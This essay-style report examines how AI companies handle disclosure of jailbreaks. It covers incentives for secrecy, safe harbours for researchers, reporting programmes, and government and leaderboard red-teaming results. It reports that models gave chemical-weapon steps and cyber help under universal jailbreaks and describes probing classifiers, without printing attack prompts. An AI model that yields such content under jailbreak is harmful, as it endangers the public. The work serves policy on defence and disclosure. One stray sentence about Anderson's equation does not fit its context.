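AI companies have similar incentives, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Companies like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. A written record of a known risk could also help someone who later sues the company for negligence. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given clear steps for making a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

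In a case like this, an attacker who finds the same jailbreak knows about the weakness, but the company's customers don't. A business choosing between two models can't take it into account, and neither can a regulator. The company's staff may also become too confident if nobody tells them about failures, or if reports never reach the right team.

Secrecy also makes outside testing harder. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) says that rigorous research often needs logits, a version of the model without safety training, and a model that doesn't change during the study. Closed systems rarely offer these. When a system refuses, researchers also can't tell whether a filter caught the request, the model declined it, or the interface cut off the answer. McKenzie and colleagues recommended making these cases indistinguishable, which would hinder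 attackers and researchers alike. In this situation, $\lambda$ cancels out of Anderson's equation.

Outsiders lose more from secrecy about a closed model than about ordinary commercial software, because they can't buy a copy of the model and examine it. Researchers therefore do much of their work on models with downloadable weights, which may have different weaknesses from the closed models that most people use.

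### Protection for researchers

Developers may forbid testing even by researchers who need no hidden information. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers and found that their terms of service prohibited jailbreaking, even for good-faith research. They knew of researchers who had lost their accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. The uncertainty led some researchers to choose safer topics or share results only with close contacts. These observations come from informal discussions among people who had decided to do such research, so they leave out anyone who was deterred from doing it.

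Monitoring makes this problem worse. Someone who sends hundreds of forbidden requests to test a classifier looks just like someone trying to break it. The strongest defence against automated attacks is to ban such accounts. Davies and colleagues could develop Boundary Point Jailbreaking only because their accounts were exempt from bans.

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue researchers, for instance under the US laws on computer fraud and on bypassing copyright protection, if they follow the rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts, either by letting universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance or by offering an independent appeal after a suspension.

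The obvious objection to protecting researchers is that attackers would pose as them. Supporters reply that protection would depend on what people did, such as reporting a flaw promptly and keeping the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who used a jailbreak to cause harm would get no protection. This reply works better for legal protection than for protection from having an account blocked, because a court can examine conduct afterwards, while a provider has to decide during the attack whether to block the account. Approving researchers in advance avoids this difficulty, but gives whoever grants approval power over who can do the research.

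Some companies had safe harbours in 2024, but these mostly covered traditional security flaws such as unauthorised access to accounts. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay researchers for reporting flaws, published standard terms that companies can use to authorise good-faith testing of AI systems. CyberScoop reports that the terms are also meant to protect research on AI safety and unintended outputs. But in August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that researchers may not feel safe reporting jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary security programmes.

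### Programmes for reporting jailbreaks

Many AI companies give outsiders no suitable way to report a flaw. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no way to report one and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

In a 2025 joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) considered how to adapt ordinary disclosure programmes for safeguard bypasses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they broadly welcomed programmes that invite the public to find ways past safeguards. They advised developers to define clearly what counts as success, fix known weaknesses before launching a programme, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned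 that sorting through reports takes a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They left open how public such programmes should be and how to handle an attack that works on several companies' models.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that participants have to sign non-disclosure agreements. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants need the company's consent to disclose even jailbreaks it has already fixed. It is also unclear whether participants may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Neither company publishes the criteria it uses to judge how serious a report is.

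Anthropic treats cyberattacks differently. After a reported jailbreak led the US government to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, the company opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, but anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish at a time agreed with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains the difference between the two programmes better than the severity of the risks does. Some extra caution about jailbreaks for biological weapons would still be reasonable, because publishing one could do irreversible harm.

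Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google says that fixing them takes long-term work across several fields, so it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. They add that the buttons let a user complain about an answer but not explain the method that produced it.

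Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them by a public standard, warn every affected company and set a deadline for publication. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC. Both Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in the question, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers.

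### What testers with special access found

Some of these barriers do not apply to governments, because OpenAI and Anthropic let public bodies test their systems with information that ordinary users never see. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, when AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it could use versions of the models trained only to be helpful and read the safety monitor's reasoning. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses. CAISI, its US counterpart, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session under certain conditions, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

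Burges Salmon adds that deep access, live signals from the classifiers and long cooperation made it possible to find more sophisticated weaknesses and fix them faster. If these signals help official testers, they would presumably help attackers too, so a company has good reason to withhold them from the public. But outside researchers who don't get them will miss some of the weaknesses that official testers find.

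Tests of 2026 models show how much protection still depends on who is attacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming how well the final version worked.

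AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security company Penligent, says that OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them.

FAR.AI's security leaderboard, by contrast, lists no universal jailbreaks for the released GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the nonprofit tested each model in July 2026 with 1,500 combinations of publicly documented techniques. Finding a universal jailbreak cost roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 after spending the equivalent of more than $14,200.

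The two results for GPT-5.6 are compatible. OpenAI may have fixed what AISI reported before FAR.AI began, and AISI's experts could invent new attacks while FAR.AI deliberately used known ones. FAR.AI calls its test a minimum standard that doesn't show a model is secure. A customer who saw only the leaderboard could easily conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks, which is the kind of false confidence critics of secrecy worry about. OpenAI did, however, publish AISI's less flattering result itself.

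Official testing can't fully replace independent research, because it covers few companies and depends on their consent. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the AI Security Institute's (AISI) work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that AISI's wider tests that year found ways to bypass every system tested, and that protection varied between companies.

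### What researchers and developers may leave out

Researchers who criticise companies for secrecy also keep some things secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak on social media before the developer has fixed it, because others could use it to collect dangerous information. They would let companies keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, as long as researchers can describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a deadline passes.

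Withholding an attack string differs from withholding a defence's design because other researchers can often learn from the general method without the string, and the affected company can receive the string privately. In Swire's terms, this gives defenders most of the benefit of disclosure and attackers much less. But outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment, so they have to trust the researchers' success rates, just as they have to trust a company's claims about its safeguards. If the developer can fix the jailbreak, a deadline for publishing the string limits how long outsiders must wait to check the results. The argument for publishing is weaker when the same string would still work on open-weight models that nobody can recall.

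Recent transparency rules similarly let developers withhold some information. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. When it asks signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, they can remove material that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The EU's AI Office still receives the unredacted documents.

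California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They may redact it where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

Under either set of rules, a developer could publish the general design of its classifiers and leave out the details that would help an attacker. Both sets of rules also protect commercial secrets, which may have nothing to do with safety. An outside researcher has no right to see the missing passages, so can't check whether a developer withheld them for safety or for commercial reasons.
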